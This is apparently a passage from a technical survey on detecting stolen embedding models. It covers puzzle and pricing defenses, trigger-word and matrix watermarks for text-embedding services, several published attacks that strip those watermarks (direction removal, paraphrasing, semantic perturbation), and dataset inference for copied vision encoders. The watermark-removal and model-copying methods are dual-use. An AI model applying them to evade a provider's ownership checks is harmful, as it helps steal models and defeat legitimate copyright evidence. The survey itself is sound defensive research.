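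A provider could still attach the same small puzzle to every query, which Dziedzic and colleagues consider useful against floods of requests. If each puzzle took one second, one machine would need 28 hours to collect the 100,000 embeddings that gave Tamber and colleagues a fair copy of Cohere's encoder, and 100 days to embed all 8.7 million of their texts. An honest company embedding the same passages would wait as long, and every search by its users would take a second longer.

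Dubiński and colleagues suggest that, instead of adding noise, a service could use coverage to set a price, a puzzle, a waiting time or an amount of disk space the user must reserve. They suggest splitting each wait into random pieces so that an attacker can't work out how the service calculates it. *How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?* (2022), a cleverhans blog post on the puzzle defense, also describes demanding more of users whose queries reveal more about the model.

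Charging more to customers who embed a broad range of texts would suit search companies better than adding noise, because their stored embeddings would stay accurate and comparable over time. But the bill could be steep. Tamber and colleagues paid $88 for OpenAI's embeddings. If deterring a thief took a hundredfold increase in price, a search company would pay $8,800 for the same texts.

Removing the noise would also weaken B4B's protection against sybil accounts, because the per-account transformations are hardest to undo when the embeddings are noisy. If every embedding is accurate, an attacker can work out the map between two accounts' embeddings from a few thousand shared queries, then divide the remaining queries among enough accounts that none of them reaches the higher prices.

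## How does a watermark in text embeddings show up in a copy?

A provider that can't identify an attacker in time can still try to identify the copy by secretly shifting the embeddings of some inputs in a direction that only it knows. A copy trained on those embeddings learns to make the same shift, so the provider can query a suspect service and check for it. Researchers call this a backdoor watermark because only particular inputs trigger it. *Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmbMarker, the first backdoor watermark for text-embedding services.

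If a text contains a certain word, the watermark shifts its embedding in a fixed direction. The surrogate learns this shift like any other effect of a word, because the attacker's loss measures only the distance to the returned embedding, which combines the text's meaning with whatever the provider added. Random noise, by contrast, averages out in training.

Honest customers also receive the marked embeddings, so the marks must be small enough not to interfere with normal use and inconspicuous enough that an attacker can't find them.

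### Why older watermarks don't work here

One kind of watermark, which Uchida and colleagues introduced in 2017, hides a pattern of bits in a model's weights. To check for it, the owner has to read the suspect model's weights, which a thief who sells embeddings keeps private. The pattern wouldn't be there anyway, because a surrogate trained on the original model's embeddings has its own weights.

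Another kind of watermark trains a classifier to give odd labels to a few secret inputs. The owner then sends those inputs to a suspected copy and checks for the same labels. This needs only query access, but it doesn't work for an embedding service, which returns no labels. Watermarks for text generators, which replace words in the output with synonyms, don't work either, because an embedding contains no words.

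### How EmbMarker marks an embedding

The provider first chooses its trigger words. Peng and colleagues counted how often words occur in WikiText, a collection of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages, and drew 20 at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%. Very common words would put the mark in too many embeddings, which would harm customers and make the mark easier to spot. Very rare words might never appear in the attacker's texts, so the copy wouldn't learn the shift.

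The provider then picks a secret target embedding, **t**, towards which the marked embeddings will move. How far each one moves depends on how many different triggers the text contains:

$$Q = \frac{\min(\text{number of triggers in the text},\; m)}{m}$$

$$e_{\text{returned}} = \frac{(1-Q)\,e + Q\,t}{\lVert (1-Q)\,e + Q\,t \rVert}$$

Here e is the true embedding, and the division scales the result back to length 1. Peng and colleagues set m to 4, so one trigger gives the target a weight of 0.25, and four or more replace the embedding with the target.

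Suppose the toy provider's secret triggers include "slept" and "sofa", and its target is (−2, 1, 2). The cat sentence, "The cat slept on the sofa", contains both triggers, so Q = 2/4 and the service moves its embedding halfway from (2, 2, 1) to the target, which gives (0, 1.5, 1.5). The toy embeddings have length 3, so the service scales this up to (0, 2.12, 2.12). The kitten sentence contains neither word and keeps its true embedding.

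The table shows what would happen to the cat sentence with other numbers of triggers.

| Triggers in the text | Weight of the target | Similarity to the true embedding | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Peng and colleagues found that most marked texts in their data had only one trigger, which barely changes the embedding. Two triggers change it a lot. If the central bank sentence also contained two triggers, its similarity to the cat sentence would rise from 0 to 0.5, because both embeddings would have moved towards the same point.

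Long documents are a bigger problem. If each trigger appears in about 0.75% of WikiText's passages, a document 30 passages long would contain four of the 20 on average. The formula would then give the target its full weight, so the service would return the same embedding for every such document, whatever its subject. Peng and colleagues tested film-review sentences, emails and news items, which are mostly too short for this to happen. A provider whose customers embed long reports would have to cap the weight or adjust it for text length.

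### Testing a suspect

To test a suspect service, the provider writes two sets of short texts, one with four trigger words per text and the other with four non-trigger words per text. The provider sends both sets to the service and computes the cosine similarity between each returned embedding and the target embedding. If the suspect model was trained on watermarked embeddings, the embeddings of the trigger texts should be closer to the target than the others.

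Peng and colleagues judge the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores. For each possible cutoff, the test compares the share of each set that falls below it, and it finds the largest gap between these shares. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. They accuse a suspect only if the p-value is below 0.005.

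The test needs few queries if the mark is strong. With five texts in each set, even completely separated scores give a p-value of 0.008, which isn't enough. With six, the p-value is 0.002. These p-values assume independent scores, but the trigger texts are all combinations of the same 20 words. If a few of those words happen to lie near the target in an encoder that isn't a copy, many of the trigger texts will too, so the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

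The provider also has to allow for a copy with different coordinates. The sign-reversed surrogate from the first section would return embeddings that point away from the provider's stored target. Peng and colleagues solved this by having the provider keep a target text secret, ask the suspect to embed it, and measure how similar the suspect's other embeddings are to the result. Reversing the signs or reordering the numbers doesn't affect that similarity, because it changes the target embedding in the same way as the others.

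### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues acted as the provider, the attacker and the customer in their experiments. They bought embeddings of 1,536 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-002 service and added the watermark afterwards, so the results don't show whether OpenAI marks its own embeddings. The attacker's surrogate was BERT with a small network on top, trained with mean squared error. The customer trained a small classifier on the marked embeddings.

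The experiments used four datasets: SST2 (sentiment in film reviews), MIND (news in 18 categories), AG News (news in four categories) and Enron Spam (emails). They range from about 34,000 texts for Enron Spam to 130,000 for MIND. The control in the table is a surrogate trained on the same embeddings without the watermark. The gap is the average similarity of the trigger texts to the target minus that of the other texts, multiplied by 100. Each figure is the average of five runs.

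| Dataset | Customer's accuracy, unmarked | Customer's accuracy, marked | Gap, control | Gap, marked copy | p-value, control | p-value, marked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.76% | 93.55% | −0.07 | 4.07 | > 0.34 | < 10⁻⁵ |
| MIND | 77.30% | 77.29% | −0.76 | 4.64 | > 0.08 | < 10⁻⁵ |
| AG News | 93.74% | 93.66% | 0.72 | 12.85 | > 0.03 | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Enron Spam | 94.74% | 94.78% | −0.21 | 6.17 | > 0.03 | < 10⁻⁶ |

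The watermark lowered customers' accuracy by at most 0.2 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. It showed up clearly in every copy. The signal was strongest for AG News, perhaps because its texts are more than three times as long as those in the other datasets and so have more room for triggers. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Enron's texts are the shortest and gave the second-strongest signal.

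Peng and colleagues tested only classification. Search is more sensitive to shifted embeddings, and in Tang and colleagues' test with CLIP, watermarking only the text embeddings made search much worse.

The copies had evidently learned that each trigger moves an embedding towards the target and that the effects add up, and had not just memorized marked examples. The gap grew steadily as Peng and colleagues put more triggers in the test texts, and it was largest with four, even where the attacker's data contained no text with that many.

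Peng and colleagues also tried an older backdoor method, RedAlarm, which returns a preset embedding whenever a text contains one rare token. Statistical tests could not distinguish any of the resulting copies from an honest model, with p-values above 0.09 on all four datasets. The attacker's texts probably contained the token rarely or never. EmbMarker's watermark also went undetected in copies when they used a small trigger set or rare triggers. With m = 1, where a single trigger is enough to swap in the target embedding, accuracy fell and the marked embeddings stood out on a plot.

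The size of the surrogate mattered less. The test detected the watermark on every dataset in copies built on three versions of BERT, with 29 million to 333 million weights, and all p-values were below 0.0003. Less accurate copying weakened the watermark. When Peng and colleagues randomly switched off 40% of the units in the surrogate's top network during training (dropout), the gap on SST2 fell from 4.07 to 0.87. With more dropout than that, the copy itself was poor.

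*WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the main experiment with the same OpenAI model and EmbMarker's default settings. It reported gaps between 3.56 and 12.76 and p-values below 0.001 on every dataset, while the unmarked controls had p-values above 0.20.

### How often would an innocent service fail?

The controls are limited evidence because they are also copies, trained on OpenAI's embeddings without the watermark. They show that the test responds to the mark, but they don't measure how often it would wrongly flag an encoder that a rival had built independently, which is the case a provider would worry about. An independent encoder may place the 20 trigger words quite differently.

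Some controls also came close to failing. On AG News the control had a gap of 0.72, not much smaller than the 0.87 that identified the copy trained with heavy dropout. On MIND the control's gap was −0.76 and varied little between runs, so the trigger words were slightly farther from the target than other words. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference in either direction, and with enough test texts it would report even a tiny one as significant, so the provider also needs to check the direction and size of the gap. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the test, which counts only a shift towards the target.

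The p-value cutoff also affects how often an independent encoder is wrongly accused. Chen's group and Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionMarker*, keep EmbMarker's basic test but trigger the mark by a text's position in the embedding space instead of its words. Both accept a p-value below 0.05 as proof of copying, which is ten times the limit Peng and colleagues use. Two of the four original controls are reported only as above 0.03, so a cutoff of 0.05 might have flagged them as copies. A provider that tested 100 independent encoders at 0.05 would expect to accuse about five of them wrongly, even if the p-values were exact.

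Using several watermarks makes false alarms more likely. WARDEN has several targets, each with its own triggers, and treats a match with any one of them as proof of copying. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of flagging an encoder that isn't a copy, the chance that at least one flags it is about 40%. Shetty and colleagues saw such false alarms with large numbers of targets. They attribute the false alarms to trigger texts that are close to a target in meaning, and recommend also looking at the size of the gap.

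### What a positive test proves

A very low p-value and a gap well above the gap for unrelated encoders are good evidence that the suspect model learned from this provider's marked embeddings. They don't show who collected the embeddings, because the company running the suspect service may have bought its encoder from someone else or trained it on embeddings that the provider's customers had published.

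The evidence also depends on keeping the target embedding secret. Shetty and colleagues gave an attacker the target embedding and let them remove its direction from every embedding before training. The p-values rose to at least 0.17, and some to 0.83 or higher, so the test no longer flagged the copies. The embeddings remained almost as useful. They also devised an attack that finds the direction without being given the target embedding.

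Keeping the triggers and target secret makes it harder for a provider to prove copying to anyone else. A judge or an arbiter would need to see them, and once they are public, future attackers can strip the mark. The judge would also need to know that the provider had chosen them in advance, because there are so many possible sets of 20 words and so many possible targets that a provider could search for a combination that made an innocent rival fail the watermark test. Depositing the secret with a third party before selling any embeddings would rule this out. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025) raises a similar conflict of interest about watermarks for generated text, where the owner of the model also holds the key.

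Finally, the provider must be able to query the suspect and get embeddings back. The test works against a thief who opens a rival embedding service, but it doesn't work as designed against a search tool that shows only its results, and it can't catch a former customer who runs the copy privately to avoid paying. A negative result doesn't clear a suspect either. Peng and colleagues found that the best trigger words depend on the attacker's texts, and someone who copied the encoder with medical papers may have sent few texts containing the provider's words. They suggest preparing several trigger sets and choosing one for each user after seeing what that user sends, which would require the provider to record which customer got which mark.

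## Do these watermarks survive attempts to remove them?

Watermarks that rely on trigger words mostly don't survive. Researchers have removed EmbMarker's watermark in four ways, three of which also worked on its successor, WARDEN. The copies usually lost less than three points of accuracy. Two later schemes, WET and ESpeW, held up in most of their designers' own tests, but those tests covered only some of the known attacks.

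### One shared direction gives the mark away

EmbMarker moves every marked embedding towards the same secret target, so unrelated marked texts end up closer together than they should be. A free encoder adds no mark, so it would still place them far apart.

In the WARDEN paper, Shetty and colleagues based an attack called CSE (Clustering, Selection, Elimination) on this discrepancy. CSE compares the service's embeddings with those of a public encoder to find the ones that probably carry the watermark, then removes what they have in common before the attacker trains a copy. They tested it on OpenAI's text-embedding-002 with the four datasets that Peng and colleagues used for EmbMarker. The table reports the gap, measured as before, and the accuracy of a classifier built on the embeddings.

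| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after | p-value before | p-value after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 3.56 | 0.99 | < 10⁻³ | > 0.04 | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| MIND | 4.69 | 0.55 | < 10⁻⁶ | > 0.21 | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| AG News | 12.76 | 0.27 | < 10⁻⁹ | > 0.22 | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Enron Spam | 5.93 | 0.59 | < 10⁻⁶ | > 0.62 | 94.6% | 95.6% |

The attack removed the watermark on every dataset. The directions it removed contained nearly all of the secret target, and Shetty and colleagues could reconstruct the target from those directions with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

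A thief can't know in advance whether a service watermarks its embeddings, and may run the CSE attack as a precaution. On unmarked embeddings, CSE reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 points on three datasets, but on SST2 accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Shetty and colleagues call the loss minor, which understates the drop on SST2.

### Several directions instead of one

WARDEN splits the trigger words into groups and gives each group its own secret target. The same share of texts carries a mark as before, but the attacker has to find every target because the provider needs only one to survive. Shetty and colleagues report that detection improved as they added targets, that CSE recovered less of each target, and that customers' accuracy barely changed. They also found that CSE still worked in some set-ups when it removed more directions, but this made the embeddings less useful.

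Two other groups then found that WARDEN fails against CSE. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*, tested WARDEN with five targets and attacked the same OpenAI service. Without CSE, the gap on SST2 was 12.2 and the p-value was below 10⁻¹¹. After CSE removed 50 directions, the gap was 6.4, the p-value was above 0.08, and WARDEN's test failed on all four datasets. The attacker's classifier lost about four points of accuracy on SST2, two on MIND, and almost nothing on the other two datasets. Fei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile*, also found p-values of about 0.1 for WARDEN on all four datasets after CSE.

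Extra targets may have helped so little because an attacker can remove 50 directions from a 1,536-dimensional embedding and keep most of its meaning. Five secret directions can easily fit within those 50. A provider could add many more targets, but Shetty and colleagues found that this raises the rate of false alarms.

### Rewording the texts

EmbMarker and WARDEN watermark a text's embedding only if the text contains certain trigger words, which an attacker can do without. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) exploit this by paraphrasing each text several times and training the copied model on a blend of the paraphrases' embeddings. Some paraphrases lack the trigger words, so the blend contains a weaker watermark.

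The table gives detection as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trigger text lies closer to the target than a randomly chosen non-trigger text. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the two groups separate perfectly. The table covers copies of a service protected by WARDEN with four targets, before and after rewording with GPT-3.5. The last column is for a copy of an unmarked service after the same rewording.

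| Dataset | WARDEN | WARDEN after rewording | Unmarked, after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron Spam | 97.4% | 68.9% | 57.3% |
| SST2 | 86.8% | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| MIND | 98.1% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 100% | 100% | 88.5% |

Rewording brought WARDEN's scores on three datasets close to those of an unmarked copy, and the copies' accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. EmbMarker's mark also weakened, and its AUC on Enron fell to 49.8%. Five rewordings of every text in all four datasets would cost about $83 at the GPT-3.5 prices that Shetty and colleagues list.

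The watermark resisted removal on AG News because its texts are much longer, and a long text tends to contain trigger words even after rewording. Shetty and colleagues point out that a thief can choose shorter texts.

### A mark in every embedding

Instead of using trigger words, WET marks every embedding by multiplying it by a secret matrix. Each number the customer receives is a weighted mixture of 25 numbers from the true embedding. To test a suspect model, the provider applies the inverse matrix to its embeddings and checks whether the results match the original ones.

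Suppose the toy service's secret rows are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The cat sentence, (2, 2, 1), becomes (4, 3, 3), and the kitten sentence, (1, 2, 2), becomes (3, 4, 3). If a thief averages the two, the result is (3.5, 3.5, 3). Undoing the matrix gives (1.5, 2, 1.5), which is exactly the average of the two true embeddings. Blending rewordings therefore leaves the mark in place, because the average still carries the same matrix. (The service also scales its embeddings to length 1, which changes the weights in the average but not the argument.)

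Shetty and colleagues tested WET on the same OpenAI encoder and the same four datasets. The detection AUC was 100% on every dataset, even with a single test text, whether or not the texts had been reworded by any of three methods. Customers' classifiers were within 0.4 points of the accuracy they had with WARDEN. Adding noise with about twice the magnitude of the embedding left the AUC at 100% but reduced accuracy on Enron to 84.0%.

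Like B4B's affine transformations, WET's matrix could hurt search much more than it hurts classification accuracy. The toy matrix raises the similarity between the cat and kitten sentences from 0.89 to 0.97, and between the cat and central bank sentences from 0 to 0.27. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that their classification tasks may not be enough to judge embedding quality, and recommend testing retrieval. A matrix close to a rotation, like the one Tang and colleagues used for CLIP, would avoid most of the distortion.

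WET's mark has other weaknesses. Shetty and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovers any row of the matrix can work out the rest, because every row is a shifted version of one secret row. WET's test also compares the suspect's numbers directly with the provider's, so it assumes that the suspect returns embeddings in the same coordinates in which the copy learned them. EmbMarker's test can cancel out a reordering of the numbers by asking the suspect to embed the target text. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) addresses copies that return rotated, scaled or shifted embeddings.

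### A different place in every embedding

Wang and colleagues' scheme, ESpeW (embedding-specific watermark), keeps the trigger words but changes how embeddings are marked. It replaces only 20% of the numbers in a marked embedding with the numbers at the same positions in the target embedding. It chooses the numbers closest to zero, which matter least to the meaning and whose positions differ from one embedding to the next.

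In the toy example, the target is (−2, 1, 2). ESpeW replaces the number with the smallest absolute value in each embedding with the target's number in the same position. This changes the cat sentence's embedding from (2, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 2) and the central bank sentence's from (1, −2, 2) to (−2, −2, 2). Their similarities to the target rise from 0 to 0.19 and 0.58, but their similarity to each other falls from 0 to −0.33. The watermark hasn't made them more similar to each other, so CSE has no common direction to find. The change looks large here because each embedding has only three numbers. In OpenAI's 1,536-number embeddings, the marked version kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, and customers' accuracy stayed within 0.2 points.

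Wang and colleagues ran CSE against all three trigger-word schemes. The table gives the gap after the attack removed 50 directions.

| Dataset | Unmarked | EmbMarker | WARDEN | ESpeW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 65.1 |
| MIND | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 72.1 |
| AG News | −4.8 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 21.8 |
| Enron Spam | 0.5 | 11.0 | −1.4 | 47.8 |

ESpeW's p-value was 10⁻¹⁰ or lower on every dataset. By the paper's own count, EmbMarker survived only on AG News, and WARDEN did not survive on any dataset. The provider could still identify the ESpeW copies when CSE removed 1,000 of the 1,536 directions, at which point accuracy on SST2 had fallen to 73.6%.

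CSE also made ESpeW's watermark easier to detect. On SST2 the gap was only 6.5 before the attack. This OpenAI encoder's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even a clean text had a similarity of 0.83 to the target, compared with 0.94 for a trigger text. Removing one direction cut the clean text's similarity to 0.06 but the trigger text's only to 0.72. Removing one direction also made the EmbMarker and WARDEN watermarks easier to detect, so an attacker who removes only one is worse off than one who does nothing.

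The results against other attacks are less decisive:

- Rewording. ESpeW's p-values stayed below 10⁻⁹, but Wang and colleagues kept only rewordings whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.90 to the original's. The WET attack accepted 0.80. Rewordings that close to the original probably keep more of its trigger words. The test used one dataset, SST2, with the open encoder NV-Embed-v2 as the victim.
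- Further training of the copy. On Enron, the p-value rose above the paper's own limit of 0.001 in three of the first ten rounds and reached 0.34 after 100. Wang and colleagues then judged the copies by the size of the gap, which still identified them.
- An attack designed for ESpeW, which looks for values that recur suspiciously often at one position. It defeated the p-value test only after the embeddings' similarity to the clean ones had fallen to 0.65.

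ESpeW also adds to the provider's computing time. Finding the smallest numbers added 16% to the running time of a 1.5-billion-weight encoder and 27% to that of a 7-billion-weight one. Choosing positions at random takes almost no time and gives a stronger signal, but it changes the embeddings slightly more.

### A mark that ignores the meaning

EmbMarker and WARDEN add the same watermark to texts with the same trigger words, whatever the texts mean. For example, Fei and colleagues note that "Happy day" and "Sad day" get an identical mark if "day" is a trigger. Their semantic perturbation attack (SPA) keeps a text's original words but adds unrelated wording to change its meaning, then measures how far the embedding moves. A marked embedding moves less because part of it is fixed. In the toy example, going from the cat sentence to the bank sentence turns an unmarked embedding by 90° and a half-marked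 one by only 60°.

The attacker then discards the texts that look marked and trains the copy on the rest, which excludes most of the marked embeddings. In the best cases, the attack found over 95% of them. It sends ten altered versions of each text, so it needs about eleven times as many queries as plain copying, but at a few cents per million tokens the added cost is small.

Fei and colleagues tested it on samples of the same four datasets, again with OpenAI's older encoder as the victim. EmbMarker's p-values rose from between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ to about 0.1 on every dataset. WARDEN's rose from between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ to about 0.01. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. ESSA, an earlier attack that also looks for marked texts, defeated EmbMarker but had almost no effect on WARDEN, so WARDEN's extra targets gave some protection.

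Whether WARDEN survived SPA depends on the cutoff, because a p-value of 0.01 is above Peng and colleagues' limit of 0.005 but below the 0.05 limit of some later papers.

Newer schemes make the mark depend on what the text means. Yang and colleagues' RegionMarker marks texts whose embeddings fall in certain regions of the space, and the mark is meant to remain detectable after attempts to remove it. Rewording a text should leave it in the same region, so the mark should survive. Changing the text's meaning should move it out of the region and remove the mark, so SPA would have no constant part to detect. But a thief who copies the encoder for one narrow subject may send few texts from a marked region, just as they may send few trigger words.

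*From Essence to Defense* (2025) also divides texts by meaning, and trains a model to give each embedding a different mark of varying strength. It reports that its mark withstood every attack tested, including CSE and changes to the number of dimensions, though EmbMarker's marked embeddings stayed closer to the originals than those of the other schemes compared. According to the paper, trigger-word schemes are vulnerable to CSE because their sets of targets are fixed. If that claim includes ESpeW, it conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues.

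### Unmarked copies that look marked

An attack succeeds when a watermarked copy scores like an unmarked one, but unmarked copies can also score high. In the rewording experiment, a copy of an unmarked service reached an AUC of 88.5% on AG News, while a copy of the WARDEN service reached only 86.8% on SST2 without any attack. A provider that used one AUC threshold for both datasets would either accuse the unmarked copy or miss the marked one.

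Wang and colleagues measured false alarms more thoroughly than the others. They ran 100,000 tests on unmarked models and found that a gap of 1.09 should occur by chance only once in 100,000 tests. They used this limit to judge the copies trained further on Enron, where unmarked copies had gaps below 0.6. But in their main experiment, the unmarked copy on AG News had an average gap of 1.11, and after CSE, unmarked copies had gaps as high as 2.5 on SST2 and 3.4 on MIND. The limit is evidently reliable only for the kind of data used to set it, and a provider rarely knows what data a suspect trained on.

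Stricter limits would reduce false alarms and help the thief, who then has to weaken the mark less.

### One secret for every customer

All four schemes protect the whole service with one set of secrets, and every test of a suspect service puts those secrets at risk. *From Essence to Defense* argues that the suspect service's operator can easily recognize test texts made up of trigger words. The operator could then refuse to answer, or could return embeddings from another encoder, and would also have learned some of the trigger words.

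If the target embeddings leak, an attacker can strip the watermark from EmbMarker or WARDEN embeddings. But Wang and colleagues show that knowing ESpeW's target isn't enough to pick out the marked embeddings, because their similarities to the target overlap with those of unmarked ones.

Wang and colleagues recommend that providers change the secret regularly, use several secrets and restrict which employees can see them. But changing the secret causes problems when customers store embeddings. With WET, embeddings of old documents would be incompatible with embeddings of new questions after the matrix changed, so the customer would have to pay to embed the documents again. With the other schemes, a customer who embeds the same text before and after the change can see whether its embedding changed, and so learn which texts are marked. Customers could make the same comparison if a provider added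 a watermark to an existing service, since they would still have the old embeddings.

Giving each customer a different secret would limit the damage from a leak and show which account a copy came from. But two accounts that embed the same text could then compare their embeddings and look for differences. The per-account transformations in B4B hide such differences better because they change every embedding, though they also make embeddings from different accounts incompatible.

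### Which attacks each scheme has faced

The watermarks' designers ran most of these tests, and outside tests have sometimes produced different results. WARDEN withstood CSE in its own paper but failed in two others. Wang and colleagues couldn't detect WARDEN on AG News even without an attack, while the WET paper reports perfect detection in that case. None of these groups has retested WET.

Nearly all of the tests also use the same OpenAI encoder from 2022, a BERT surrogate and the same four classification datasets, which together contain about 317,000 training texts. No paper has shown whether a watermark survives in a copy like those of Tamber and colleagues, which were trained on millions of texts and used for search, or how much the watermark would harm the provider's search customers.

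The table covers the four schemes for which the papers by Shetty's group, Wang and colleagues, and Fei and colleagues give comparable results. "Removed" means the provider's test no longer reliably identified the copy. An asterisk marks results that come only from the scheme's designers, and "untested" means none of these papers reports the combination.

| Attack | EmbMarker | WARDEN | WET | ESpeW |
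|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing shared directions (CSE) | Removed on 3 or 4 of 4 datasets, depending on the paper | Mostly survived in its own paper; removed on 4 of 4 in two others | Untested | Survived on 4 of 4* |
| Rewording | Removed on 3 of 4 | Removed on 3 of 4 | Survived on 4 of 4* | Survived on the 1 tested, in a milder form* |
| Finding marked texts by similarity (ESSA) | Removed on 4 of 4 | Survived on 4 of 4 | Untested | Untested |
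| Changing the meaning (SPA) | Removed on 4 of 4 | Removed on 4 of 4 at a cutoff of 0.005, but not at 0.05 | Untested | Untested |
| Adding noise | Untested | Untested | Survived on 4 of 4 until the embeddings were badly damaged* | Untested |
| Further training of the copy | Untested | Untested | Untested | Survived on the 1 tested, after a change of test* |

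## How can an owner prove that a suspect vision encoder was copied?

The text watermarks in the last two sections change the answers a service sends out. The owner of an image encoder can also look for evidence in the suspect encoder's behavior, and researchers have tried two approaches. In dataset inference, the owner looks for traces of their private training images, which a copy can inherit. Encoder watermarks are secret behaviors that the owner trains into the encoder before selling access to it.

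In published tests, dataset inference and watermarking both distinguished copies from encoders trained on other data. But the dataset inference tests left out the hardest case, an encoder trained independently on the same images. The most successful watermark was tested only against attacks much like the one it had been trained to survive.

### Why the classifier test doesn't carry over

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced dataset inference for classifiers in 2021. A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each class, and training pushes the boundaries between regions away from the training examples. A private training image therefore tends to lie farther from the nearest boundary than a new image. A copy shows a similar difference, even though the thief never saw the private images, so the owner can check a suspect model by measuring these distances.

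An encoder has no classes and therefore no decision boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues tried using the training loss instead. They computed it with the victim's projection head and tested whether it was lower for private images than for public ones. The signal was much weaker than for classifiers. They suspect that encoders overfit less because they train on heavily altered images. Each image gets a new crop and new colors every time it is used, so the encoder has little chance to memorize it.

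### Comparing crowds of embeddings

*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, a later paper from the same group, gets a stronger signal by comparing whole sets of embeddings. An arbitrator, such as a law enforcement agency, receives the owner's private training images, fresh images of the same kind and the suspect encoder. The test has four steps:

1. Split the private images into two parts, A and B.
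2. Embed part A with the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings.
3. Embed part B and the fresh images with the same encoder, and compute how likely each embedding is under the mixture.
4. Run a t-test, which checks whether part B's embeddings are more likely on average than those of the fresh images.

A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as a sum of K bell-shaped clusters:

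$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here h is an embedding, and each cluster has a share π, a center μ and a spread Σ. The log-likelihood, log p(h), is high where part A's embeddings are dense. If the encoder learned from the private images, directly or through the victim, part B's embeddings should fit part A's distribution slightly better than the fresh images' embeddings do. Otherwise, both should fit equally well.

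The difference is too small to detect from one image. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the mixture is one cluster with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood of h is then −0.92 − h²/2. If h² averages 1 for part B and 1.2 for the fresh images, the average log-likelihoods are −1.42 and −1.52. This gap of 0.1 is small compared with the standard deviation between images, which is 0.7 to 0.85. With 100 images in each set, the t-statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) is about 0.9, which often happens by chance. With 10,000 images in each set, it is about 9, which would almost never happen by chance.

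The arbitrator calls the suspect stolen if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value leaves the question open.

### What the test found

The group trained two victim encoders with SimCLR, one on CIFAR10 and one on house numbers (SVHN). The third victim was a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimSiam. They copied each victim with the InfoNCE loss, using 50,000 queries for the two smaller victims and up to 250,000 for the ImageNet one. They also trained independent encoders on other datasets. The table gives p-values, each averaged over three runs.

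| Suspect encoder | CIFAR10 victim | House-number victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 3×10⁻¹³¹ | 3×10⁻¹²⁵ | 4×10⁻³⁶ |
| Copy, queried with house numbers | 0.007 | 6×10⁻⁴¹ | 3×10⁻⁴ |
| Copy, queried with CIFAR10 | 8×10⁻⁶⁰ | 1×10⁻¹⁷ | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| Copy, queried with STL10 | 4×10⁻¹⁴ | 7×10⁻¹⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| Copy, queried with ImageNet | 4×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻¹² | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
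| Independent, trained on house numbers or CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

All 12 copies fell below 0.05, and all six independent encoders stayed above it. The test worked best when the thief had queried with the same kind of data as the victim's.

The margin was much narrower for the ImageNet victim. Its training set is more than 20 times as large as the other victims', and an encoder probably overfits less to each image when it trains on more. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, so the trace in a copy of a modern commercial encoder could be even fainter. An arbitrator could partly compensate by testing more images.

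The group also tried to hide the copies by shuffling the numbers in each embedding, padding it with zeros, or applying a linear transformation such as scaling. None of this worked, because the arbitrator fits a new mixture to whatever numbers the suspect returns. The p-values stayed at or below about 10⁻¹⁵ for the smaller victims. For the ImageNet victim, they rose from 0.00015 to between 0.0007 and 0.0085, still under the cutoff. Shuffling shouldn't affect the fit, so the rise from 0.00015 to 0.0007 after shuffling probably reflects variation between runs.

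### Two measures of similarity

The group also proposed two scores that measure, without training a downstream classifier, how closely a suspect encoder resembles the victim. Both compare the two encoders' embeddings of the same 20,000 private images, after subtracting the average and scaling each embedding to length 1.

The cosine score is the average cosine similarity between the two encoders' embeddings of each image, ignoring its sign. The mutual information score measures how much one encoder's embeddings reveal about the other's:

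$$I(v, s) = H(v) + H(s) - H(v, s)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the embeddings are, and H(v, s) is the entropy of the two encoders' embeddings joined end to end. If the encoders have nothing in common, H(v, s) equals the sum of their separate entropies and I is 0. The group estimated the entropies from the distances between neighboring embeddings, then rescaled the result so that a randomly initialized encoder scores 0 and the victim scores 1.

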